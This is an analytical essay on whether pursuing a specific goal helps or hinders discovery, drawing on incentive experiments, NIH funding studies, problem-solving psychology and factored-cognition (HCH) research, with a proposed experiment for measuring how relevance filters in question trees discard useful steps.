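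This task resembles a search with stepping stones more closely than the model does. Someone who moved the stand to the school had to make large changes to at least two other settings before profits matched those from the old strategy. Anyone who judged the school by the first day's takings would probably have gone back to the business district.

Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to different pay schemes. The francs in the table are the experiment's own currency, worth one US cent each.

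| How the volunteers earned money | People | Share who found the best location |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed 50 francs per period | 51 | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten periods | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but the game ended early if profits in the first ten periods were below 800 francs | 71 | 45% |
| The same threat, with 250 francs in compensation if the game ended early | 78 | 65% |

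People who earned half of all profits mostly adjusted the previous manager's recipe. During the first ten periods, they chose a new location 51% of the time, compared with 82% for those whose early profits didn't count. Among people who shared in profits from the start, those who were more risk-averse were also less likely to find the best strategy.

The fixed-wage group came closest to working without an objective, since its members had no financial reason to care about profits. They found the school more often than people who earned a share of profits from the start, although that difference could be chance (p = 0.09). They did clearly worse than people who knew that profits would count later. Only 55% of the fixed-wage group kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of the group with delayed rewards.

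The best scheme kept the goal but delayed the measurement, much as the clade score does for coding agents. The lemonade stand result is fairly bad for the strong form of the thesis, because people with the least incentive to pursue the goal were less likely to reach it than people whose incentive was delayed.

The experiment has an advantage over the Howard Hughes comparison, because random assignment rules out the selection of better people. But it lasted about an hour and had only three locations. Participants also got a clearer hint about where to look than scientists usually get, because the previous manager wrote in his letter that he had never tried the other locations and that they might need a very different strategy.

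### Money for one disease, patents for another

The lemonade experiment varied when participants were rewarded, but everyone could choose their own location. NIH data are better evidence of what happens when a funder chooses the topic.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied where the benefits of medical research end up. The NIH has 27 institutes and centres, many of them devoted to a disease or a part of the body. Committees score the applications, and each institute funds those assigned to it in order of rank until its money runs out. An application just above the cutoff is probably about as good as one just below it. Some research areas have more applications just above the cutoff than others, so they get extra money more or less by luck. The economists used this extra money to estimate how funding affects patents held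 by private companies.

An extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents. The same money produced about 1.4 more patents in the disease area that received it and 2.2 in others, though these figures don't add up to 2.7 because they were estimated separately. For example, a cancer institute might fund a study of cell division in frog embryos that could also help people who study ageing or the regrowth of tissue.

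The estimates are too imprecise to show that more of the benefit goes to other diseases than to the intended one. A second method, which used ordinary differences in funding instead of windfalls, gave 2.7 patents in the same area and 2.3 elsewhere. Sorting the patents was also difficult because the average patent had links to seven institutes. The economists assigned each patent to the institute that had funded the largest share of the NIH papers it cited. The safest conclusion is that roughly half the patents fall outside the disease area that the money was meant for.

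This supports the weak form of the stepping-stone thesis. An official who judged cancer grants only by their results in cancer would miss about half of their effect on patents, and might cancel work that another field needed.

Someone who wants a cancer treatment still has good reason to fund cancer research. If the 2.2 patents in other areas were spread evenly over the other 26 institutes and centres, each would get about 0.08, compared with 1.4 for the area that received the money. The real spillovers are surely uneven, and some diseases may gain a lot from research on a closely related one. But for a typical pair of diseases, funding research on the one you care about looks much better than funding research on the other. People gain from ignoring which disease a grant is meant for only if they would be happy with a treatment for any disease.

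The spillovers therefore fit the second reading of the strong form, which is about finding something great of any kind, much better than the first. But they are incomplete evidence even for the second reading, because these scientists had their own aims, which the NIH's reviewers had approved.

Patents are also an imperfect measure of breakthroughs. The same $10 million produced only about 0.08 patents connected to drugs in late trials or already on the market, or roughly one for every $130 million. Most of the other patents probably had little effect on patients.

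An earlier study covered 365,380 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007. SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, reports that 8.4% of them led directly to a patent, while about 31% produced research that a private company's patent later cited. According to *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), an MIT press release on the study, about 35% of grants with a clear disease focus led to patents, compared with 30% of the rest. By this measure, goals don't seem to have hurt and may have helped slightly. But the other grants were also tied to projects, so the study compares practical aims with more scientific ones.

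### The price of choosing the topic

Even if a funder knows which topic it wants studied, scientists may be unwilling to work on it. Myers (2020) examined this in *The Elasticity of Science*, using NIH calls for research on particular topics. Each call set aside roughly $2–3 million for a fairly narrow topic, according to *Scientist led or mission oriented* (LSE, 2019), Myers's description of the work for a general audience.

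Scientists mostly applied when the topic was close to what they already did. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, similarity to earlier work influenced the decision much more than the amount of money available. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that a funder had to quadruple the money, at an extra cost of about $1 million a year, to make a scientist move by one standard deviation, which Myers regards as a small change of direction.

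Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants also tended to be more productive, which may more than make up for the high extra cost of targeted research. The 2018 version concluded more cautiously that directed and undirected research had similar costs and benefits at the funding levels of the time.

This comparison also has a selection problem, because better scientists may have produced more on any topic. This bias runs in the opposite direction from the one in the Howard Hughes comparison, where the scientists with more freedom may have been better to begin with.

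These calls also don't test very distant goals. If most applicants were already working close to the topic, the NIH was mainly asking them to take a step they could see how to take, and Stanley and Lehman make an exception for such goals. But the high price of moving people further suggests that a funder who announces a distant goal may get proposals for slightly adjusted versions of what applicants were already doing.

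A funder could separate the effect of freedom of topic from other factors by choosing scientists in the usual way, then assigning them to two equal groups by lot. One group would have to keep their proposed topics, while the other could change topics at any time. Within each group, some would get three years before a review and others seven, all with the same yearly budget. Reviewers who didn't know which terms each scientist had been given could then count major results on the proposed topic separately from major results on other topics. If the stepping-stone thesis is right, freedom of topic will matter even among people given the same amount of time. On the first reading of the thesis's strong form, the free group should also do better on their originally proposed topics, which seems much less likely.

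### Targets that rule out the safe option

Some funders set far more demanding goals than an NIH call does. During the Second World War, the US government's Committee on Medical Research paid mostly for work on specific problems that needed quick answers. The effort contributed to the mass production of penicillin, blood substitutes and treatments for malaria. Scientists already knew that penicillin killed bacteria, so the work on it was partly scaling up an earlier discovery, though that still required new science. Leaving everyone to follow their own interests would have been a poor way to get the drug to soldiers quickly.

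Programme managers at DARPA, the American military's research agency, and ARPA-E, its counterpart for energy, routinely set technical targets, fund several teams with different approaches to each one, and can stop paying a team that misses its milestones. Manso's model doesn't rule this out, even though it seems to be the opposite of what he recommends. The threat of losing funding helps by discouraging researchers from slacking, but it also pushes them towards methods that are sure to produce something, and either effect can be larger.

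In the lemonade stand game, the threat cut the share of people who found the school from 80% to 45%. Ederer and Manso point out that this effect depended on the earnings threshold they chose. People could earn the required 800 francs in the first ten periods by following the previous manager's advice, so staying in the business district was safe. If the threshold had been too high to reach there, the threat might have pushed people to look for a better location.

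A milestone that existing methods can't meet could have a similar effect on a research team. But the manager would stop work that missed the milestone, even if it was a stepping stone to the final goal. Funding several approaches at once gives some protection against this, as long as the manager doesn't judge them all by the same early test.

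## Do people solve problems better without a goal?

Psychology experiments with small puzzles suggest that people who pursue a specific goal usually reach it, even when the route leads away from it for a while. But they often learn less about how the puzzle works than people who explore it freely. Psychologists can record every move in these puzzles and see how people change direction, whereas researchers studying research funding have to wait years to find out whether a change of direction helped.

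### Means-ends analysis

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. It used means-ends analysis, a method they thought people use too. The program compares the present state with the goal, finds an important difference, and picks an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something blocks the action, the program makes removing the obstacle a subgoal and applies the same method to it.

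The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. It has three pegs, A, B and C, with a small, a medium and a large disc stacked on A. The aim is to move the stack to C, one disc at a time, without ever putting a disc on a smaller one. The most important difference between the start and the goal is that the large disc isn't on C, but it can't move while the other two are on top of it. Moving those two to B becomes a subgoal. The small disc blocks the medium one, so moving the small disc becomes a further subgoal, which the program can achieve at once by putting it on C. The medium disc then goes to B, the small disc goes on top of it, and the large disc goes to C. Moving the other two onto the large disc takes three more moves, which makes seven in total.

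A simpler search might score each position by the number of discs on C. It would gain a point when the small disc first landed there, then get stuck after the medium disc moved to B, because the next useful move takes the small disc off C and loses the point. Means-ends analysis makes that move anyway, since it completes the subgoal of clearing the way for the large disc. Subgoals let the method succeed here because they temporarily replace the original measure of progress with a better one. Splitting a hard question into a tree of easier subquestions relies on the same idea.

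### Bringing travellers back

Some puzzles don't break up into subgoals so easily. In the hobbits-and-orcs puzzle, also known as missionaries and cannibals, three hobbits and three orcs have to cross a river. Their boat holds two and needs at least one rower. If the orcs outnumber the hobbits on either bank, they kill them, although a bank with no hobbits is safe. The shortest solutions take 11 crossings, and this is one of them:

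| Crossing | In the boat | On the far bank afterwards | Total across |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, over | 2 orcs | 2 orcs | 2 |
| 2, back | 1 orc | 1 orc | 1 |
| 3, over | 2 orcs | 3 orcs | 3 |
| 4, back | 1 orc | 2 orcs | 2 |
| 5, over | 2 hobbits | 2 hobbits, 2 orcs | 4 |
| 6, back | 1 hobbit, 1 orc | 1 hobbit, 1 orc | 2 |
| 7, over | 2 hobbits | 3 hobbits, 1 orc | 4 |
| 8, back | 1 orc | 3 hobbits | 3 |
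| 9, over | 2 orcs | 3 hobbits, 2 orcs | 5 |
| 10, back | 1 orc | 3 hobbits, 1 orc | 4 |
| 11, over | 2 orcs | 3 hobbits, 3 orcs | 6 |

Usually two travellers go over and one brings the boat back. At the sixth crossing a hobbit and an orc have to come back together, which looks like a waste of the previous trip. But sending back one hobbit would leave the other outnumbered on the far bank, and sending back one or two orcs would put the orcs in the majority on the near bank. The only other legal move is to undo the previous crossing by sending back the two hobbits who just arrived. Both legal moves leave two travellers on the far bank, so a solver can't tell which is right by counting travellers.

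The trap is milder than the dead ends in the mazes. If a solver counts the travellers across only when the boat has returned to the near bank, the total goes from 0 to 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 before the last trip brings it to 6. It stays level once but never falls. Counting slightly less often therefore keeps the measure from misleading the solver, although it gives no help at the sixth crossing.

Most people solve the hobbits and orcs puzzle. Knowles and Delaney (2005) gave it to 70 students in *Lasting Reductions in Illegal Moves Following an Increase in Their Cost*, and all but six solved it within 20 minutes. The students had practised on a version with two hobbits and two orcs, which may have helped. Most positions in the puzzle also have only one legal way forward and one way back, so anyone who keeps going and avoids undoing the last crossing has few chances to get lost.

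People also attempt many crossings that break the rules, but carelessness about the rules doesn't seem to explain why they take long routes. In *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems*, Jeffries, Polson and colleagues (1977) compared four versions of the puzzle with different cover stories. The story greatly affected how many illegal moves people made, but not how many legal moves they needed. Knowles and Delaney penalised some students for letting the orcs outnumber the hobbits. Each time, the student had to rate the pleasantness of ten words before carrying on. These students broke the rule less often, but the penalty made no difference to their number of legal moves.

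Schmalhofer and Polson (1986), in *A production system model for human problem solving*, suggest that people use two conflicting rules of thumb. The means-ends rule is to send many travellers over and bring few back. The balance rule is to try to keep equal numbers of hobbits and orcs on each bank, which helps keep the hobbits alive but takes no account of the goal. Their computer model of a solver chooses between the two rules at random.

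Neither rule is enough on its own to find the route in the table. At the sixth crossing, a hobbit and an orc have to cross together, which follows from the balance rule but not from the means-ends rule. At the third crossing, two more orcs have to join the one already across. The means-ends rule allows this, but under the balance rule a single hobbit would cross instead, and every legal crossing from there leads back towards the start. So someone who gave up on the goal and only kept the banks balanced would never finish.

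Schmalhofer and Polson also tested whether people work out where a move leads before making it. They gave 120 students a harder version, with five of each creature and a boat for three. Two-thirds of the students could see every possible crossing and the position it would produce. These students needed about 28 legal crossings on average, compared with 27 for the others, although 11 are enough. Schmalhofer and Polson conclude that the students ignored the extra information. It may also have been useless to them, because seeing the next position doesn't help much if you can't tell whether it is closer to a solution.

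Giving people a subgoal can help them solve a problem. Simon and Reed (1976), in *Modeling strategy shifts in a problem-solving task*, fitted a computer model to the effects of giving people a hint and of letting them solve the puzzle a second time. The hint described a position they would have to pass through. In the model, people tend to start with the balance rule and switch to means-ends analysis later, and the hint makes them switch sooner. So the hint helped people by making them more goal-directed, but whoever wrote it already knew the solution. Solvers can work out the subgoals of the Tower of Hanoi from its rules, but Schmalhofer and Polson point out that river-crossing puzzles don't allow this.

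### Solving a puzzle without learning its rule

People can reach the answer to a problem without understanding why it works. Aditomo describes a 1982 experiment by Sweller, Mawer and Howe in which students had to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. Alternating the two moves, starting with multiplication, solved every problem, but many students had difficulty noticing this even after solving a long series of them.

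One problem was to turn 31 into 3 by multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69, in any order and as often as needed. The solution goes from 31 to 93, 24, 72 and then 3. Both multiplications move the number further from the goal, the first from 28 away to 90 and the second from 21 away to 69. Subtracting first looks less bad because it gives −38, which is only 41 away, but both moves make a negative number more negative, so the student can then never reach 3.

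A student can avoid the trap by working backwards. The last move could be 72 − 69, which makes 72 a subgoal, and 72 is 24 × 3. This reasoning relies on these particular numbers, so the student doesn't need to notice that the moves alternate. But the experiment, as Aditomo describes it, didn't include a group without a goal, so it can't show that the goal kept students from seeing the pattern.

John Sweller, an educational psychologist, later made that comparison. He and Marvin Levine asked people to find their way through mazes that followed a simple rule. Those who knew the exit's location learned less about the rule than those who didn't. In 1983, he, Mawer and Ward extended the idea to physics and geometry. Some students had to find one named quantity, while others calculated as many quantities as they could. Students who practised without a specific target were later more likely to work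 forwards from the given information, as experts tend to do.

For example, suppose a triangle has angles of 50° and 60°, and one side continues past the third corner to make an angle X outside the triangle. A student told to find X works backwards from it and sets herself the subgoal of finding the third angle inside the triangle. A student told to find any angles she can starts with the two known angles, gets 70° for the third, and then gets 110° for X. Both do the same calculations, but only the first has to keep an unfinished subgoal in mind. Researchers call the advantage of practising the second way the goal-free effect.

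In 1996, Regina Vollmeyer, Bruce Burns and Keith Holyoak more clearly separated solving a problem from learning how it works. Their participants adjusted the temperature, salt and other conditions in a simulated tank and watched how the numbers of several sea creatures changed. One group had target numbers to reach from the beginning, while the other explored the tank without them. Both groups then tried to reach those targets, and afterwards a new set. They did about equally well on the original targets, but the people who had explored freely did better on the new ones.

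This is good evidence that a goal can narrow what people learn. It gives much less support to the strong form of the stepping-stone thesis, at least if that thesis means that giving up a goal makes a person more likely to reach it. People who explored first did as well on the original targets as the group that had practised on them, but no better. They also learned what the targets were before being tested, so they lacked the goal only during practice.

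Research on reading has found a similar trade-off. Across 52 comparisons, people who received learning objectives or questions before a text learned more of the relevant material, less of the rest, and slightly more overall.

### Too much to remember, or the wrong thing to look for?

Sweller's explanation is that means-ends analysis fills up working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind. The solver has to remember the present state, the goal, the difference between them, and any unfinished subgoals, which leaves little capacity for noticing patterns. Vollmeyer and her co-authors put more emphasis on what people look for. They distinguish searching for a sequence of moves that reaches the goal from searching for the rules that govern the system. People with a specific goal tend to do only the first, while people without one have more reason to form and test hypotheses.

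Age differences provide some evidence for the memory explanation, because working memory declines as people get older. In *Instructional compensation for age-related cognitive declines* (2001), 40 young and 40 old adults learned a computerised maze, with its end point given either as a specific location or in more general terms. The young adults did better in every condition, but the gap was much smaller when the goal was general. We would expect this if a specific goal takes up working memory, since older people have less of it. But the gap might also have shrunk because the general goal made the task easier for everyone.

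The search for rules explains another result better than saved memory does. *When the goal gets in the way* (2009) tested people on problems with a set of scales. Some people with a non-specific goal discovered the rule. But when the examples hid it, people with non-specific goals fixated on wrong hypotheses, and people with specific goals didn't. If free exploration only saved memory, we would have little reason to expect misleading examples to hurt the explorers more, but people who test hypotheses can easily get attached to a bad one.

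The same study found that, among people who never discovered the rule, those with a specific goal were faster and more accurate on difficult problems. This comparison somewhat favours the specific-goal group, because it leaves out the most successful explorers. But people with specific goals also did better on a later test of difficult problems. Free exploration seems risky, because it helps people who find the rule but leaves the others worse off than if they had practised the task they had to do.

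The right goal can also help people learn. *Goal Specificity and Learning* (Nhouyvanisvong and Koedinger, 1998) reviews findings that both specific and non-specific goals can help, and describes the theory that a goal helps when it suits what people need to learn. In a physics game that Koedinger had worked on with Craig Miller and another colleague, students place electric charges to steer a puck into a net. Students who only tried to score learned less physics than those who played with no goal. They also learned less than students who had to make the puck follow a specified path, which was the most specific goal. Following a path requires understanding what the charges do all the way along it, whereas you can often score by adjusting the charges until the puck goes in.

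The psychologist John Anderson (1993) defends goals more strongly, treating means-ends analysis as central to human thought and arguing that people acquire complex skills by learning many separate rules about what to do in pursuit of a goal. The Tower of Hanoi fits this view quite well. People usually begin with guided trial and error, avoiding moving the same disc twice in a row, and often end up with the full strategy of nested subgoals, so they discover a general method while pursuing a specific goal. Anderson's account is also compatible with the results from the simulated tank, because rules learned in pursuit of one set of targets may be less useful for another.

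### Room to explore

All these tasks are small enough for free exploration to cover a large part of them. In hobbits and orcs, a solver can reach only 16 legal positions, and even the shortest solutions pass through 12 of them. In the triangle problem, a student who calculates every angle will calculate X. Similarly, the outer walls of the hard maze confined novelty search, which soon ran out of places to go other than the goal.

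Teachers run into this limit when they use the method. Greg Ashman, in *The Goal-Free Effect*, writes that a problem has to be open enough for students to explore with what they already know, but constrained enough that they will probably reach the unstated goal. Simple geometry problems meet both conditions. When he tried a problem about the depth of water in a tidal harbour, his students didn't find the features he had in mind. The lemonade stand task also had far too many possible choices to explore fully, and there a delayed reward worked better than a fixed wage.

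## What does a tree of subquestions lose by keeping only relevant ones?

Some AI researchers hope to answer research questions by splitting them into a tree of easier ones, but a filter that keeps only the relevant subquestions may discard one that the answer depends on. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver can tell from the rules which subgoals will help, so means-ends analysis can split the puzzle into parts without missing anything. Research questions rarely come with such rules. How much such losses matter is still largely a matter of argument, because experiments on these trees have mostly measured other things.

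### Humans consulting copies of themselves

Researchers call this approach factored cognition. Ought, a non-profit, ran several early experiments on it, and its introduction *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get its answer at once. If each of those copies uses 100 copies of its own, you have 10,100 helpers, most of whom know nothing about your question beyond their own small task.

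Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives the idea a more exact form in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). He imagines a man, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Christiano offers HCH as a precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a person would conclude with unlimited help. Nobody can build HCH's infinite tree of people, but developers could train a model to predict what a person would say after consulting that same model. This is appealing for safety because such a system should reach its answers through small steps that a person might have taken.

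HCH achieves nothing if every Hugh passes his question on unchanged. As a commenter under Christiano's post explains, Hugh has to answer the questions he can and split the rest. Suppose someone had run a tree like this in 1885, soon after Edison noticed that a current could cross the empty space inside a light bulb:

- How could a machine do long calculations quickly?
  - How can it add two numbers?
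    - How can a wheel that reaches ten move the next wheel on by one?
    - How can the wheels turn faster without jamming?
  - How can it store a number?
  - How can it print the result?

The Hugh at the top sees only the answers to his three subquestions. The Hugh who works on adding sees his own question and the answers to his two subquestions. Every question in the tree is sensible, but none leads to the vacuum tube, because nobody has any reason to ask about light bulbs.

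Another commenter asked what a limited version could do if each person had one day and ten questions, with ten levels in total. Christiano guessed that it could roughly get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, provided people could pass each other references to longer documents. He added that most people are less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. A tree of that size contains about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years, so its members could pursue a huge number of odd questions if they thought to ask them.

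### Where the filter acts

Christiano's definition lets Hugh ask whatever he likes, so it doesn't include a relevance filter. Designers add one when they tell workers to ask only subquestions that help with the question above, and workers may also do this without being told. They can apply the filter when they propose a subquestion, assign it a budget, or summarise its answer for the level above.

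The loss is hardest to see when it happens as workers propose subquestions. A worker who wants to know how a machine can add never writes down a question about light bulbs, so the finished tree has no record of the omission.

A worker may also write down an odd question but give it too little time. In Ought's designs, each worker divides a budget among the subquestions. If a worker has 100 hours and gives 99 to adding, storing and printing, the question about light bulbs is still in the tree, but one hour isn't enough to explore many subquestions of its own. This matters for a stepping stone whose value appears only several levels further down.

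Summaries leave out whatever the worker above didn't ask about. Suppose the worker who studies jammed wheels notices that electric relays could replace the wheels. He may leave this out, because his question was about jamming. Once he has answered, he can't mention it if another branch runs into a problem that relays would solve. Work is also wasted because branches don't share what they find. The commenter who described how Hugh splits questions points out that workers in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

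Requiring workers to include only relevant findings in their summaries discards useful surprises. Designers could instead ask workers to report anything interesting they find. But critics of HCH have pointed out that a very large tree would then select for messages that people feel compelled to pass on, whether or not they are true. A false but persuasive claim would need to arise only once among a billion workers, because people would then keep passing it up to the top of the tree.

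### A route with four steps

To illustrate how quickly such losses add up, we made a simple model with invented numbers. The route to an answer runs through four subquestions, each below the last, and each has a 0.2 chance of passing the filter, independently of the others. The whole route survives with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or in one of every 625 trees on average.

The designers could also keep a random 10% of all candidate questions, however irrelevant they seem. A step is then lost only if it fails both the filter and the random draw, so it survives with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and the route survives with probability 0.28⁴, or about 0.006. This is still very low because the subquestions of a randomly kept question face the same filter. Exempting everything below a randomly kept question would raise the probability to about 0.12.

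Sharing subquestions between projects helps much more. Suppose ten projects with unrelated root questions put their subquestions in one archive, which keeps a question if it passes the filter for any of the ten. A step is lost only if all ten filters reject it, so it survives with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, and the whole route survives with probability 0.63.

These remedies cost money because they also keep many useless questions. To estimate how many, suppose that each question suggests ten candidates, one of which is the next step on the route, and that the filter passes the other nine at the same rate.

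| What the tree keeps | Chance that a step survives | Chance that the route survives | Average number of questions at the fourth level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that pass the filter | 0.2 | 0.0016 | 16 |
| The same, plus a random 10% of all candidates | 0.28 | 0.006 | 61 |
| Questions that pass for any of ten roots | 0.89 | 0.63 | 6,350 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

In each row, the chance of keeping the route equals the share of the 10,000 possible questions that the tree keeps. For the same number of questions, keeping some at random is therefore no more likely to preserve the route than loosening the filter. This assumes that useful steps pass the filter as often as useless ones. If useful steps pass more often, loosening the filter works better than adding random questions, but if they pass less often, as in a deceptive search, it is better to pick all the questions at random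 than to use the filter.

The archive is more efficient because ten projects share its questions. That works out to about 635 fourth-level questions per project, and each project has a 0.63 chance of keeping its own route, assuming that all ten routes lie within the same pool of candidates. Per question asked, the archive keeps ten times as many routes as ten separate trees would.

This is roughly how the vacuum tube reached the people who built computers, since each step towards it was relevant to somebody's project. But by then the tubes were also in constant use, which made them hard to miss. Someone who consults an archive of 6,350 questions has to find the right one, and if they search for entries similar to their own question, they are filtering by relevance again.

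### Where independence fails

Ten projects help only if their filters reject different questions. If all ten are about calculating machines, or if one language model judges relevance for all of them, they may reject the same ones. Ten projects that act as only three independent filters would keep a step with probability 0.49 and the whole route with probability 0.06. An archive should therefore combine projects from different fields, even though less of each project's work will be immediately useful to the others.

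The four steps may also not be independent, which would make the model too pessimistic. Someone who knows enough electrical engineering to see the point of the first odd question will probably see the point of the next. If the filter always passed either all four steps or none, the route would survive with probability 0.2 instead of 0.0016.

A question may also have many possible routes to its answer. If there are 1,000 separate routes and each has a 0.0016 chance of surviving the filter, at least one survives about 80% of the time. A filter can therefore discard nearly every route and still be quite harmless, as long as any answer will do.

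On the other hand, the model assumes that somebody proposes every step. If nobody writes down the question about light bulbs, it can't be among the random 10%. Only an archive that includes someone already interested in light bulbs would help.

### Could better workers avoid the loss?

A capable model might see that an odd question is relevant. If this raised the chance of keeping each step from 0.2 to 0.9, a four-step route would survive 66% of the time, and most of the problem would disappear. But as in circle packing, the model is most likely to see the connection when somebody has already written about it.

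Models may also fail to use abilities they have. A recent comparison of about 170,000 reasoning traces from 17 models with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud found that people nested problems inside each other and monitored their progress, while models mostly chained one step after another. The difference was largest on poorly defined problems. The models were capable of the behaviours that went with success but often didn't use them. The traces were not trees of subquestions, and a harness can impose nesting, so the finding is only a reason not to assume that a model will look far ahead without prompting.

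Workers could instead ask, "What else is worth exploring?", which HCH allows. Ought's plans for factored cognition relied heavily on similar questions. A worker would first ask how to approach a problem and only then ask for the result of that approach. A tree with a large budget could use most of it to choose how to split the question.

This reply does show that the fault lies in how people use the tree, not the tree itself. But whoever answers the new question still needs a way to decide what is worth exploring. If he picks whatever seems likely to help with the root question, he applies the same filter one level higher. If he picks whatever seems interesting, he has the same weakness as the judge models in *OMNI-EPIC*. He also knows little about the rest of the tree, so he can't easily tell which areas other workers have already explored.

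A better argument is that trees preserve variety by pursuing subgoals separately. An idea about storing numbers doesn't have to compete with an idea about printing them, much as lexicase selection protects a candidate that does well on a single subgoal. But all the subgoals come from the same root question, so the vacuum tube could still be rejected as irrelevant on every branch.

### Checking an answer that somebody already has

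The tree may be meant for checking answers rather than discovering them. Someone checking a mathematical proof needs only the steps that support its conclusion, so a filter that removes the failed attempts and lucky accidents that led to it saves time. Christiano's post includes a version like this, called max-HCH, in which a learning algorithm produces the answers and a person evaluates them with help from the same system.

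Ought moved in this direction too, switching from experiments in which people broke down tasks to ones in which they broke down the evaluation of experts' work (*What we do and why*, 2019). Ought then tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it.

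Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The experimenters accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. They then looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
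| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The trees helped the judges tell some true claims from false ones, but the experiment can't show whether the deeper trees were better than the shallow ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the results depended on how their estimates were combined. With three other ways of combining them, accuracy on the deeper trees ranged from 55% to 67%. Ought also chose the settings in the table after seeing the data, so new trees would probably give worse results.

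Even the best settings rejected more than half of the true claims. Ought examined 12 true claims that the judges had rejected under a different setting, and found that the evidence for six of them was ambiguous or indirect. One review, for example, describes a woman's bad week in a way that makes the film sound good without saying so. No sentence in that passage provides much support alone, so a person who picks quotations one at a time may leave out evidence that would be convincing as a whole. Relevance was only part of the problem, because mistakes by the experts who built the trees also contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

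The stepping-stone argument therefore applies less to checking answers than to discovering them, but checking can still lose evidence that looks irrelevant on its own. If a model finds answers by optimizing a misleading score, even a perfect checker can only reject the bad ones and can't supply an answer the model never found.

### What the other experiments measured

Ought's best-known attempt at solving problems with isolated workers used a chain of people instead of a tree. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans had 103 programmers work on 40 mathematical programming puzzles between September and November 2018. Each programmer had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players worked for 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem,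 and solved four of the 40.

Goldhaber and Evans don't conclude that splitting up work is a bad idea. The players were inexperienced, their time was unevenly spread over the problems, and nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone. Some failures also weren't caused by missing ideas. For example, a chain of 41 people made good progress on one problem but never found a one-line bug.

A player who commented on the post said he made the most progress when the previous person had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. At other times, he spent his whole turn reading a ten-page document. Short turns therefore favour the questions that a relevance filter would keep, because a worker can finish them in ten minutes without knowing why they matter. Short turns work less well for vague leads that might become useful only much later.

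The discussion under the post also describes an experiment in which people learned to use a tool and passed what they knew to the next person. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps by discouraging them from experimenting. If so, even a good summary in a subquestion tree might narrow what the next worker tries.

Early tests with language models used questions that were easy to split. Ought built a system around GPT-2 that turned questions such as "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" into simpler ones, looked up each answer with Google and combined the results. It got about 30% right. EleutherAI, a research group, tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic and found that it made more mistakes as the nesting got deeper, since one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. In both tests, the needed parts are clear from the problem's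 wording, so a failure means that the model split the problem badly or got a part wrong, not that it rejected something whose value was still hidden.

Neither these studies nor the large comparison of reasoning traces directly tests whether a tree loses unrelated stepping stones, although 60% of the 1,598 papers surveyed in that comparison dealt with splitting problems up. Comparing only final answers can't reveal this loss, because a tree that dropped the crucial question looks the same as one whose question was too hard.

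### An experiment that would measure the loss

A direct test needs questions whose routes to an answer are available to the experimenter but not to the model. A program could invent a chemistry of 2,000 substances with made-up names, visible properties such as colour and hardness, and fixed rules for the result of mixing any two. Each root question would be how to make one of these substances. The experimenter could measure each question's difficulty in advance by the length of the shortest route from the starting materials, as in a maze.

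The experimenter would prepare two versions of every question. In one, the substances along the route look more and more like the target. In the other, the rules are identical but the program has shuffled the colours and other visible properties, so appearance gives no guidance. Language-model workers would then try to answer each version, with the same number of simulated mixtures per question, under five conditions:

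1. Workers pursue only the subquestions that a model rates as relevant to the question above.
2. They also pursue a random tenth of the questions that the model rejects.
3. Ten trees with different targets share an archive of results.
4. Workers must spend a tenth of their budget on asking what else is worth exploring.
5. Workers choose among the proposed subquestions at random.

The program would record every proposal, budget and summary. Because it has the route on record, it could identify whether a missing question on that route was never proposed, ran out of budget or disappeared from a summary. The experimenter could then put the question back and rerun the tree. If the workers still failed, the missing question wasn't what had stopped them.

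If the stepping-stone thesis is right, the relevance filter should beat random choice when the route resembles the target, but lose most of this advantage when the route doesn't, particularly if it is long. If the filter clearly beats random choice in both cases, the model is probably judging relevance by something more useful than resemblance, and the argument against filtering is much weaker.

A cheaper study could estimate how often real research questions are misleading, which an invented chemistry can't show. It would measure the figure that the model above set at 0.2. Specialists would take discoveries published after a language model's training ended and list the earlier questions that each discovery depended on. The experimenter would mix these with questions from the same fields and years that led to no discovery, then have the language model rate how relevant each question seemed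 to the problem that question was meant to help solve.

A test of the model's relevance ratings needs to include questions that led nowhere, because otherwise a model that rated everything as relevant would look excellent. Suppose a model passed 80% of the useful questions and 20% of the others at each level. All four questions on a four-step route would then be kept 41% of the time. Also keeping a random tenth of all candidates, regardless of rating, would raise this only to 45% and more than triple the number of questions at the fourth level.

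## Does oversight by approval penalise useful exploration?

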